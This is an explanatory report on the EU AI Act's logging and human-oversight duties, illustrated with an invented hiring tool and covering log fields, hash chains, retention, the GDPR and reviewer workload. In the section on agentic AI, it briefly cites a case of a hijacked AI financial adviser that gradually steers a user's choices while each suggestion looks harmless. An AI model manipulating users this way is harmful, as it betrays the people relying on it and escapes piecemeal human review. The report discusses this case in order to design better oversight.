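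The logged events should provide "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the word "traceability" occurs only once in the Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping, and that the Act never defines it. The paper interprets all three purposes of logging as concerning the system as a whole. A provider could then argue that its log only has to show how the hiring tool behaves in general, and need not allow anyone to reconstruct one applicant's rejection. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since none of the purposes mentions the people affected. But a deployer can hardly monitor a screening tool without looking at individual recommendations.

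The system must be able to generate logs, and the companies involved must keep the logs it generates, but neither rule expressly forbids an employer from switching logging off. The employer must follow the instructions for use, so the provider should state there that logging must stay on. It would be safer to build the tool so that the employer cannot switch logging off.

Only remote biometric identification systems have a fixed minimum. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 12(3) their logs must be able to contain:

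- the start and end of each period of use, with date and time
- the reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The third item covers only searches that produced a match. This protects passers-by, whose faces need not stay in the log, but an investigator who relies on the minimum record can check for false matches but not for people the system missed.

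### The two draft standards

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into something engineers can follow. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of the trustworthiness series that also includes the draft transparency standard. It cites the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as a document users need in order to apply the draft.

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation for logging in any AI system, while the European standard relates that foundation to the Act and contains the annex that maps its own clauses to the legal requirements. A provider that follows only ISO/IEC 24970 would therefore have a sound logging system but no European mapping to support a presumption of conformity. This division follows the Vienna Agreement, which European and international standards bodies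 have used since 1991 to avoid duplicating work.

Neither standard appears to have been published in final form by early December 2026. The enquiry on the European draft ran from 28 May to 27 July, according to Serbia's standards institute, and the standards seller iTeh lists its planned publication date as 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* entry still lists it there. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but lists only a final draft for the European version, which iTeh expects in June 2027. If both dates hold, providers will have about six months before the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. The Commission must also still cite the European standard in the Official Journal.

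Only the opening pages of the European draft are public, but they define traceability for the purposes of Article 12. The draft describes it as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition fills the gap in the Act, but narrowly. The hiring tool could work exactly as the software firm sold it and still recommend rejecting 40 per cent of suitable applicants, and an authority checking logs that met this definition would find nothing wrong.

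The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. A recruiter's failure to open an application before rejecting the applicant can therefore be an event.

### Choosing the events

To decide what to log, the provider should start from its risk analysis. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging* (2025), the enquiry draft of the international standard, treats risk as the main reason for logging. It requires developers to consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant ones to log. They must also justify their criteria in the technical documentation.

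For the hiring tool, the software firm could check each stage of the process for what might go wrong. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, describes five stages. The software extracts information from the CV and the job description, converts it into numbers that a model can compare, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist. A person then makes the final decision. An error at the start carries through to the end. If the software loses the applicant's most recent job because the CV has two columns, a log that begins with the score will show the 34 but not what caused it.

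Punzi and colleagues concentrate on tools that rely on another company's general-purpose model, which they consider the hardest case. The software firm can log what it sent to the model, what came back and which version name the supplier gave, but not what happened inside the model. If the supplier changes the model and keeps the version name, log entries from before and after the change will appear to come from the same system.

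How useful a log is depends on who chooses the events it records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined the records that AI agents produce and found that they serve debugging better than accountability. For instance, a record might show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) offers a possible reason. It describes a workshop on the Act's requirements at a start-up, with about ten people in development and related roles. They prioritised requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those that mainly served verification as box-ticking. The study covered one small company whose products are not high-risk, and one of the researchers was the company's AI governance officer. But if developers elsewhere think the same way, they will log software crashes carefully and neglect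 the events that a rejected applicant would need recorded.

Standard tracing software can reduce the work of record-keeping. *Traccia* (2026) builds on OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for following a request through a program, and demonstrates its platform on an invented loan approval assistant. The paper suggests that running the program can meet the logging duty and several others under the Act as a side effect. That is plausible for times, versions and the order of steps, which tracing software captures anyway. But someone has to configure the software to treat an unopened application as significant.

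Even a careful provider will miss some events that should be logged. The international draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that this can change afterwards. The European draft has a clause headed "Continual reassessment of events to log". The software firm should review its list of events after each complaint or incident, although adding an event type will only help with later applications.

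### A sample entry

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed AI tool for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, checks each log for a system identifier, a time, an input reference, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. It also checks for the system version, because nobody can reproduce a result without knowing it. The list is sensible, but Article 12 prescribes no fields for a hiring tool, so the paper is wrong to call them mandatory.

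The invented record below covers one rejected applicant. It needs two entries because the recruiter acts several hours after the tool, and existing entries in a secure log can't be changed.

| Field | Entry 8,112 | Entry 8,139 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 09:12:07 (UTC+1) | 14 March 2028, 16:40:31 (UTC+1) |
| Event | Tool issues recommendation | Recruiter confirms rejection |
| System version | Tool 2.3, model of February 2028, cut-off 60 | Tool 2.3 |
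| Applicant reference | R-7Q4K | R-7Q4K |
| Input reference | File number of the stored application | None |
| Output | Score 34, reject | None |
| Warning | Dates of one job unreadable | Warning shown to recruiter |
| Overseer's action | None yet | Recruiter O-12 confirmed after 4 seconds without opening the application |
| Chain code | Calculated from this entry and the code of entry 8,111 | Calculated from this entry and the code of entry 8,138 |

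The second entry is more revealing because it shows that the recruiter confirmed the tool's recommendation despite a warning that the tool had not read the CV properly. Without that entry, the employer would know only that a person had been involved.

Whether Article 12 requires the second entry is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and version numbers is not enough for compliance when people and AI work on a decision together. It proposes that logs also record who had authority at each point, when oversight took place and who owned the final decision, illustrating this with a made-up hiring process. The Act's text supports this less than the paper suggests. It expressly requires logs to identify the people who verify results, but only for remote biometric identification, which implies that the legislators did not mean to require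 this everywhere.

Software firms would still be wise to log the recruiter's action. Their customers have to monitor how the tool operates, and an employer cannot do that properly without knowing whether recruiters read anything before they confirm. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible. Even a complete log does not fulfil the duty to oversee the tool, because logging and human oversight are separate duties, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes.

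*ComplianceAtlas* also flags systems that log only a sample of events. Sampling may be enough to track average scores, but if the hiring tool logged one application in ten, about 720 of the 800 suitable people it recommends rejecting each year would have no log record to rely on.

### Revealing later changes

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can secretly rewrite it. After a complaint, the employer might be tempted to replace "without opening the application" with more favorable wording. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

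A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code. The same data always give the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that produce it. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on that entry and on the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is entry number n, hₙ is its code and H is the hash function. In a toy example, H multiplies the previous code by 10, adds the applicant's score, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from zero.

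| Applicant | Original score | Original code | Score after tampering | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 34 | 62 | 54 | 82 |
| 3 | 72 | 13 | 72 | 19 |

Someone has raised the second applicant's score from 34 to 54. The third applicant's score is unchanged, but its code has changed from 13 to 19, and every later code would normally change too. This toy function has only 97 possible codes, so a forger could quickly find a false score that produces the original code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make that search infeasible.

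The method works only if somebody else has a copy of a later code, because a company that controls the whole log can change an entry, recalculate the codes and present a consistent chain. If the software firm hosts the log, it could send the latest code to the employer every evening. After any later change to that day's entries, the log's code would no longer match the employer's copy.

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged or an entry that was false from the start. It also cannot show that someone has deleted the most recent entries, unless an outsider holds the code of a deleted entry. A company could also keep two chains and show them to different people, who would notice only if they compared codes.

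Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much making a signed log survive a crash slows it down. The prototype applied a simple text-matching rule to each request and issued a signed receipt for the record. When it let the computer write records to disk later, it handled about 27,200 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds, but a crash could erase the latest records. Waiting for the disk each time prevented this loss but cut the speed to about 240 requests a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds.

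The slower method would be fast enough for the hiring tool. At 240 entries a second, it could write 40,000 entries, two for each of the year's applications, in under three minutes. A service that handles thousands of requests a second would have to weigh speed against the risk of losing records. Beshane ran the tests on one computer, without a network and with a fixed rule in place of an AI model, so the figures cover only the logging component, not a complete system. They deserve some trust because Beshane also reports that the prototype released with an earlier paper on the same project did not reproduce that paper's performance claims.

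The signed receipts might be the most useful part of the design. Anyone who keeps a receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. If the hiring tool sent the employer a receipt with each recommendation, the software firm could not easily deny making the recommendation.

The provider must also decide what happens when the system cannot write to the log, for example because the storage is full. The international draft requires the technical documentation to specify this. A hiring tool can stop until someone fixes the problem, since a few hours' delay is unlikely to harm anyone, but stopping some medical devices would be more dangerous than leaving a gap in the log.

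### Storing and finding the records

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. The ten-year period in Article 18 covers documentation, not logs, although *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* cites that article for both.

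Who controls the logs depends on where the tool runs. The employer will usually hold them if it installs the tool on its own servers, and the software firm will if it runs the tool as an online service. These articles do not expressly require the firm to give the employer a copy, so an employer that cancels its subscription could lose access to the records of its own hiring decisions. The contract should cover the employer's access to the logs, including after cancellation.

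The bigger problem is that the employer only has to keep entries for six months. If it deletes each entry at that point, and the 20,000 applications arrive evenly over the year, then by the end of the year it will have deleted about 10,000 entries, including those for about 400 of the 800 suitable applicants whom the tool recommended rejecting. A rejected applicant who learns eight months later that a less qualified friend got an interview, and then complains, may find that the employer deleted the record two months earlier.

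The problem is worse when recruitment is concentrated in part of the year. An employer that takes all its graduate applications in October could have deleted every entry by May, leaving nothing to compare with the next round's results. Patterns of discrimination often emerge only from such comparisons.

The Act requires employers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. *ComplianceAtlas* automatically checks the stated retention period only against the six-month minimum, so an employer can pass with a period that is too short for its system. Employers should keep hiring logs at least until the time limit for a discrimination claim has passed, plus a margin for claims made on the last day. These limits differ between member states, so a single setting is unlikely to suit every customer. Once someone complains, the employer should also suspend deletion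 of the relevant entries.

The European draft may push providers in this direction. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft's public text requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Losing a job to another candidate is arguably irreversible, since the employer will rarely dismiss the person it hired. But the provider decides whether a harm counts as irreversible, and the wording could still change before publication.

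At two kilobytes per application, a year of entries for the hiring tool would take up about 40 megabytes, so storage costs do not justify deleting them early.

An investigator will usually start with a name and a rough date, but the sample log identifies the applicant only as R-7Q4K. To find the right records, the employer therefore needs a protected list linking names to references, and someone authorised to use it. The employer should occasionally test the process by picking a few rejected applicants at random and trying to reconstruct what happened to each.

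### Logs and data protection

A log entry about a rejected applicant or the recruiter is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies under the AI Act, and it requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A provider that logs everything and keeps it for ten years as a precaution would probably break the law. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* therefore includes deletion policies among its record-keeping checks.

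Logging references instead of copies avoids much of the conflict. The CV can stay in the recruitment system, where the employer needs it anyway, and the log can point to it. The two retention periods then have to match. If the employer deletes CVs after six months but keeps log entries for two years, entries older than six months will point to files that no longer exist, and nobody will be able to run those applications through the tool again.

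The applicant's reference should be random. A hash of the applicant's date of birth would be easy to reverse, because people between 18 and 78 have only about 22,000 possible dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly to find the match. Beshane gives the same warning about any field with few possible values. A random reference avoids this weakness, provided the list matching references to names is stored elsewhere with tighter access. The entries remain personal data for anyone who can use that list.

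Checking whether the tool disadvantages older applicants requires knowing their ages, but the log does not need to contain them. When there is a reason to check, an authorised analyst can also use the pseudonymous references to link the scores to the applications.

An applicant may ask the employer to erase the record. The GDPR makes an exception for data that the law requires an organisation to keep, so the employer can refuse during the six-month minimum. After that, it needs a more specific reason, such as a possible legal claim. Under the GDPR, an applicant who needs the data for a legal claim can also ask the employer to keep data that it would otherwise delete.

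Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual way to allow erasure is to keep the content outside it. The chain stores only a hash of each entry's content combined with a long random number. To erase an entry, the employer deletes the content and the random number. The remaining hash keeps the chain intact, but nobody can use it to guess what the entry contained.

For recruiters, the concern is surveillance. The sample log shows that O-12 spent four seconds on an application. The employer has a good reason to know how often recruiters confirm rejections without reading the applications, but it could also use the same data to rank them by speed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limiting what such logs may be used for, restricting access by role, setting retention rules and extracting only the minimum evidence that a dispute requires. For the hiring tool, this could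 mean that managers see weekly figures for the whole team, and only a designated person can identify O-12, and only after a complaint.

These limits protect the quality of the log as well as the staff. Recruiters who expect their employer to judge them on the time they spend can leave an application open without reviewing it, and the log will then overstate how long they spent on the review.

### What a log cannot show

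The hiring tool's log contains 18,000 recommended rejections a year, including 800 of suitable people. The log doesn't show which rejections are mistaken because it records the tool's scores, not whether they were right. To find the mistakes, someone has to independently assess a sample of the rejected applications, which can be drawn from the log.

Many engineers think about logging in a way that can overlook wrong decisions made by working software. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of both drafts by the German electrical engineering association, the international draft requires logs to capture information including error codes, severity levels, retry attempts and recovery steps. These details help when software fails, but a mistaken rejection usually produces no error message because the software has technically worked.

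A log also does not show why the system produced an output. Entry 8,112 records a score of 34 but not whether the unreadable dates, a career break or the wording of the CV caused it. If the firm still has the application and the exact version of the tool, it can enter the missing dates and see whether the score rises. If it does, the dates mattered in this case, which may be all the applicant needs to know. The firm cannot run this test if the tool relied on a supplier's model that no longer exists.

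Harms that nobody defined as events are the hardest to trace. Suppose the tool gives lower scores to applicants who spent a long time caring for a relative. The log has a complete set of entries for each of them, but no alert goes off and no field links these applicants. An analyst who suspected the pattern could look for it in the applications, provided the employer had not deleted them. People who did not apply because the tool's reputation put them off do not appear in the log.

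## What human oversight requires of the system and its overseers

A log can record that a recruiter confirmed a rejection after four seconds, but it doesn't establish whether the recruiter had the knowledge, time and power to decide differently. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose those people and equip them for the job. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act shows that the 2026 amendment left the text of Article 14 unchanged.

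### The aim and the division of work

Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It has to work under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For the hiring tool, the main remaining risk is that suitable applicants are rejected, since it recommends rejecting 800 of them each year. The most foreseeable misuse is that recruiters confirm its recommended rejections without reading the applications.

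Article 14 allows a person to oversee a system without taking part in every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose action is needed for each decision, from a human "on the loop", who watches a running process and can step in. It classes Article 14 oversight as "on the loop". A recruiter who clicks "confirm" 18,000 times a year is in the loop but may not be overseeing anything, while a colleague who reads some of the rejected applications each week and can reopen them may protect applicants better. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present.

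The employer must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* reads that article as requiring a person in the loop. An arrangement that complies with one law may therefore breach the other.

Under Article 14(3), a provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software firm could build in a screen that prevents recruiters from confirming a rejection until they have opened the application. It could also leave a weekly check of rejected applications to the employer. In both cases the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on the market, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

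The provider should also check that the employer can realistically follow the instructions. The compliance checklist by Punzi and colleagues covers whether measures left to the deployer are feasible, whether the provider has explained how to carry them out, and whether the two companies have a way to exchange feedback as new risks emerge. Article 14 does not expressly require such an exchange, but it makes sense for a hiring tool because recruiters will often notice a new kind of mistake before the provider does.

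### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | The overseer must be able to | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the tool misses 40 per cent of suitable applicants, and can see that rejections have jumped since an update |
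| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The tool asks for the recruiter's own view before it shows the score |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 34 does not mean a 34 per cent chance of being suitable |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter advances an applicant whom the tool recommended rejecting |
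| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state | The recruitment manager stops the tool after a faulty update |

Point (b) mentions automation bias, the only cognitive bias named in the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The reference has been in the text since the Commission's 2021 draft. The European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments, but the final recitals don't explain the psychology.

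The wording is also weak, since the provider must only enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, not prevent it. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) overstates this duty by listing "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. But Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, and a warning does little to achieve that if overseers have forgotten it after reviewing two hundred applications.

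### Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping

The Act does not define the verbs in points (d) and (e), but they describe different actions, and a system may allow some but not others. Suppose the tool gives an applicant 34 points and recommends rejection.

- The recruiter disregards the output by setting the score aside and judging the application without it. The applicant may still be rejected.
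- The recruiter overrides the output by changing "reject" to "advance" before the recommendation takes effect.
- The recruiter reverses the output by undoing a rejection that has already taken effect. The employer withdraws its rejection email and reopens the application, which helps only if the vacancy is still open.

Stopping the system affects every applicant. If an update makes the tool misread all two-column CVs, correcting individual results would leave most of the affected applicants rejected. Somebody has to halt the tool, and Article 14 requires it to halt in a safe state. For a hiring tool, this would mean that new applications wait for a recruiter and no more rejection emails go out, including those already queued when the stop button is pressed.

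The screen's design also affects how freely recruiters use these powers. If confirming a rejection takes one click and overriding it takes a written justification and a manager's approval, recruiters short of time will probably confirm. The software firm could require the same short explanation for either choice.

### Two people for biometric identification

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also bars the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a camera system matches a stadium visitor's face to a list of banned people, one guard's agreement is not enough to turn the visitor away. Under Recital 73, the two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

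The benefit of this rule depends largely on the guards checking matches separately. If each guard wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent. If the second guard always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Independent checks also miss more true matches than a single check would. If each guard recognises 90 per cent of the true matches, both will confirm only 81 per cent of them.

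Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the rule only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces and border authorities are among the most likely users of this technology, so the exemption could cover much of its use. Even where it applies, Articles 5(3) and 26(10) prohibit the police from making a decision based solely on a match if it would have adverse legal effects on someone. Those two provisions don't cover border control.

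### The people the deployer appoints

Under Article 26(2), deployers must choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority for the task, and must give them the "necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms. In the hiring example, competence would include knowing what the job requires, and training would cover the tool's typical mistakes. A recruiter with authority can advance an applicant against the tool's recommendation without asking permission. Support should include enough time to read the applications.

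The employer decides who the overseers are. In her opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who this person is or exactly how companies should comply. She observes that some companies have rehired dismissed senior staff as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. She also argues that the systems penalise the person who overrides them. A recruiter with a target for processed applications has formal authority to reopen a rejection, but doing so takes time away from meeting the target.

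According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), organisations can, and often must, distribute oversight across individuals, levels of management and even separate companies. At the employer, recruiters could handle individual applications while an analyst watches the weekly rejection rates and the head of recruitment decides whether to stop the tool. The employer then has to make clear who acts on what. Otherwise, an analyst who sees rejections of older applicants rise might do nothing, assuming that recruiters are dealing with it.

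Deployers have to act on what overseers find. Article 26(5) requires an employer to suspend the tool if there is reason to believe that it presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. The employer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. An employer is unlikely to fulfil these duties if it has not appointed anyone who can recognise such a risk.

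Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe their oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so a job applicant or works council may find no document that explains who oversees the hiring tool.

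### The separate duty on AI literacy

Article 4 sets a more general duty for staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. It has applied since 2 February 2025, as Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) notes. The original wording required companies to do their best to give these staff "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since the 2026 amendment, companies must take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and the article now states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

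According to Recital 8 of the amending regulation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a strict obligation did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones. The change does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems. An introductory course on AI might satisfy Article 4, but Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the competence their task needs. Until Article 26(2) applies in December 2027, however, Article 4 contains the only general training duty in the Act that applies to recruiters.

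### The draft oversight standard

The candidate standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3. Its clauses are not freely public, and DIN sells the draft from €105.20, although the British standards body BSI offered a "Read draft and comment" option on its consultation page. DIN's contents list is public, but it shows only the draft's topics, not its requirements.

The draft divides oversight measures into three categories:

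- retrospective review, in which a person checks results afterwards
- alert-triggered intervention, in which the system calls for a person
- continuous monitoring, in which a person watches while the system runs

Several other headings address problems that the Act leaves open.

| Heading in the draft | A question it could settle for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How quickly must a recruiter correct a rejection? |
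| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What protects people if nobody can act in time? |
| Overload and conflict | What happens when recruiters have more applications than they can read? |
| Limitations on residual risk | How much risk may the software firm leave to the employer? |
| Testing for automation bias | Must the firm test whether recruiters follow wrong recommendations? |

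The heading on testing is promising because testing goes further than the awareness that Article 14 mentions. The draft also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving to a safe state. For biometric identification, it covers reviewers' independence and technical means of blocking unreviewed results. StandICT.eu lists the same main audience for it as for the transparency draft, so it will mostly guide software firms rather than the employers who decide how much time recruiters get.

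The enquiry on the oversight standard closed on 7 October 2026, and no result appears to have come out by early December. A positive vote could lead straight to publication under exceptional measures adopted by CEN and CENELEC, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The enquiry on the quality management standard closed at the end of January, and on 19 October the Commission announced that standard's citation in the Official Journal, the first for a standard of this kind (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)). At the same speed, the oversight standard would reach the Official Journal around the end of June 2027, about five months before providers of Annex III systems need it.

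Public access may improve once the standard is final. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) notes that in March 2024, in a case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice required full publication of a harmonised standard for the first time. The ruling probably does not give the public access to drafts.

Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that the Commission would also issue guidelines on the high-risk obligations. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, has been on sale since November 2025, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), but following it would not give providers a presumption of conformity with the Act.

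### Choosing a measure by the time available

A provider does not need the finished standard to choose sensibly among the three categories. It can compare the time before an error causes harm with the time a person needs to prevent it. Oversight can prevent the harm only if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

The invented figures below show how the answer changes from one system to another.

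| Error | Time to harm | Time a person needs | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring tool rejects a suitable applicant for a job that will be filled in three weeks | 21 days | About 8 days: up to 7 until the weekly review, 5 minutes to decide and 1 day to reopen the application | Retrospective review |
| A hospital system loses the signal from a patient's sensor | 30 minutes | 15 minutes: 2 to notice the alarm, 5 to decide and 8 to reach the patient and act | Alert-triggered intervention |
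| An autonomous ferry fails to recognise a small boat ahead | 60 seconds | 45 seconds for an operator who is already watching: 10 to notice, 10 to decide and 25 to stop | Continuous monitoring |
| A surgical robot's instrument drifts towards an artery | 0.2 seconds | About 1 second | An automatic limit on movement |

The frequency of review matters as much as the category. If the employer reviewed rejections monthly, it would discover most mistakes after filling the job. Review would still help the software firm improve the tool, but it would come too late to help the applicant.

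Alerts work only for problems the system can detect. The hospital system can detect a lost signal. The ferry's software cannot raise an alarm about a boat it has not recognised, so somebody has to keep watch. The hiring tool can flag unreadable dates, but it normally gives no alert when it rejects a suitable career changer, so its decisions also need retrospective review.

Continuous monitoring is demanding for the person who does it, and developers can leave the operator's needs until too late. In *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, Johnsen and Aminoff (2024) assessed an autonomous ferry project and its shore control room on a nine-level scale of how ready a technology is for the people who will work with it. The ferry had already reached level 4 to 5 on the matching scale for technology, but the project had only partly met levels 1 and 2 for human readiness.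 The team had done a lot of work on the operators' needs but had not documented it systematically. The researchers filled the gaps, for example by defining measures of workload and of how well operators understand the situation. A provider that has these measures before it builds the control room can still change the design cheaply.

Where no person could react in time, as with the surgical robot, the protection has to be automatic. A surgeon can press the stop button afterwards, but that does not prevent the first injury. Article 14(3) requires oversight commensurate with the risks, so a provider should not count the surgeon's presence as protection against an error that takes 0.2 seconds.

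With AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, it may be unclear when harm begins. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a hijacked financial adviser whose individual suggestions look harmless while it gradually steers the user's choices. A reviewer who approved each suggestion separately would miss the steering. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes adding oversight that looks ahead to what an agent may do. It argues that Article 14 already obliges providers to design agents for this kind of oversight if reacting afterwards is not effective enough.

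### The time it takes to review 18,000 rejections

A suitable oversight measure still fails without enough people to carry it out. The employer can estimate the workload by multiplying the 18,000 recommended rejections by the time needed to review each one.

| Time per rejection | Total per year | Suitable applicants a reviewer passes in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,500 hours | About one every two hours |
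| 20 seconds | 100 hours | 8 |
| 4 seconds | 20 hours | 40 |

In five minutes, a recruiter can read a CV and a short cover letter, compare them with the job requirements and check whether the tool misread anything. The recruiter might notice that a two-year gap was parental leave, or that an applicant did the same work under a different job title. Five minutes is therefore enough to form an independent opinion on most applications for office jobs.

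In twenty seconds, the recruiter can see the score, the latest job title and any warning. That is enough time to catch a blank file or an application for the wrong vacancy, but the recruiter could hardly judge whether a career changer has the right skills. For such less obvious questions, the recruiter has to rely mostly on the score, which the review is supposed to check. In four seconds, the pace in the sample log, the recruiter can do little more than read the recommendation and click.

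The thorough review would be nearly a full-time job. It would also remove most of the reason for buying the tool, because reading all 20,000 applications without AI, at five minutes each, would take only 1,667 hours. If the applications all arrived in October and the employer wanted to answer within four weeks, the thorough review would need nine or ten full-time reviewers. Overload is therefore a predictable result of how the employer uses the tool, and the employer should plan for it before October.

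Article 14 does not require the employer to spend the same time on every rejection. Suppose that 3,000 of the 18,000 rejected applicants scored just below the cut-off or carried a warning, and that these include 500 of the 800 suitable applicants. Reading all 3,000 applications for five minutes each takes 250 hours. The employer could then read a random tenth of the other 15,000, which takes 125 hours and should include about 30 more suitable applicants. In 375 hours, the recruiters would have seen about 530 of the 800. If they had spent the same time on rejections picked at random, they would have seen only about 200.

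The random part finds few people, but without it the employer would never look at the applicants the tool confidently scored low, and those scores may include its worst mistakes.

This plan leaves 13,500 applications unread. It could still count as effective oversight of the system under Article 14, but rejecting those applicants on the tool's recommendation alone raises a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR. The employer could instead use the tool only to decide which applications recruiters read first, although that would save less time.

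The same calculation should cover the 2,000 applicants whom the tool recommends advancing. They need less attention because interviewers will probably identify the 800 who are unsuitable, whereas nobody interviews the suitable applicants whom the tool rejects.

### Whether the responsibility falls on the right people

Critics of Article 14 disagree about whom it burdens too much. Laux and Ruschemeier focus on the provider. Only providers have an explicit duty concerning automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where the overseers work. Psychological research attributes it to individual, motivational and organisational factors as well as design. The software firm can design a clear screen, but it can't stop the employer from giving a tired recruiter 400 applications to check in one morning. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly groups the factors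 that help or hinder oversight into the system's technical design, the overseer's individual characteristics and the working environment, of which the provider directly controls only the first.

The Act gives providers some influence over the employer. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, which must include the oversight measures, so the software firm could write that recruiters need five minutes per rejection. Article 26(3) preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources, but only for carrying out the measures indicated by the provider. An employer that allowed only twenty seconds would then breach its own duty to follow the instructions.

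The weakness is that a firm selling its tool as a way to save time has little commercial reason to write an instruction that uses up 90 per cent of the saving, and a competitor could win the customer by asking for less. The draft standard's clauses on overload and residual risk might set a minimum for all firms, depending on what they contain. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the standards should refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the Act should regulate the bias directly as a risk. They also point out that enforcement would be hard. To prove that a recruiter relied too much on the tool, an authority would have to know which applicants were suitable.

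Others worry about the overseers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who reviews 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves the wrongful freezing of customers' accounts. That allows 96 seconds per proposal in an eight-hour day without breaks. The book uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who is blamed for a system's failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it.

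Legally, the blame should not stop with the reviewer, because the Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer and none on the overseer personally. Under the GDPR, the organisation remains accountable for its use of personal data regardless of who approved it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further and treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. It would correct the error in the agent's reasons for proposing the freeze rather than rely on a reviewer to catch it later.

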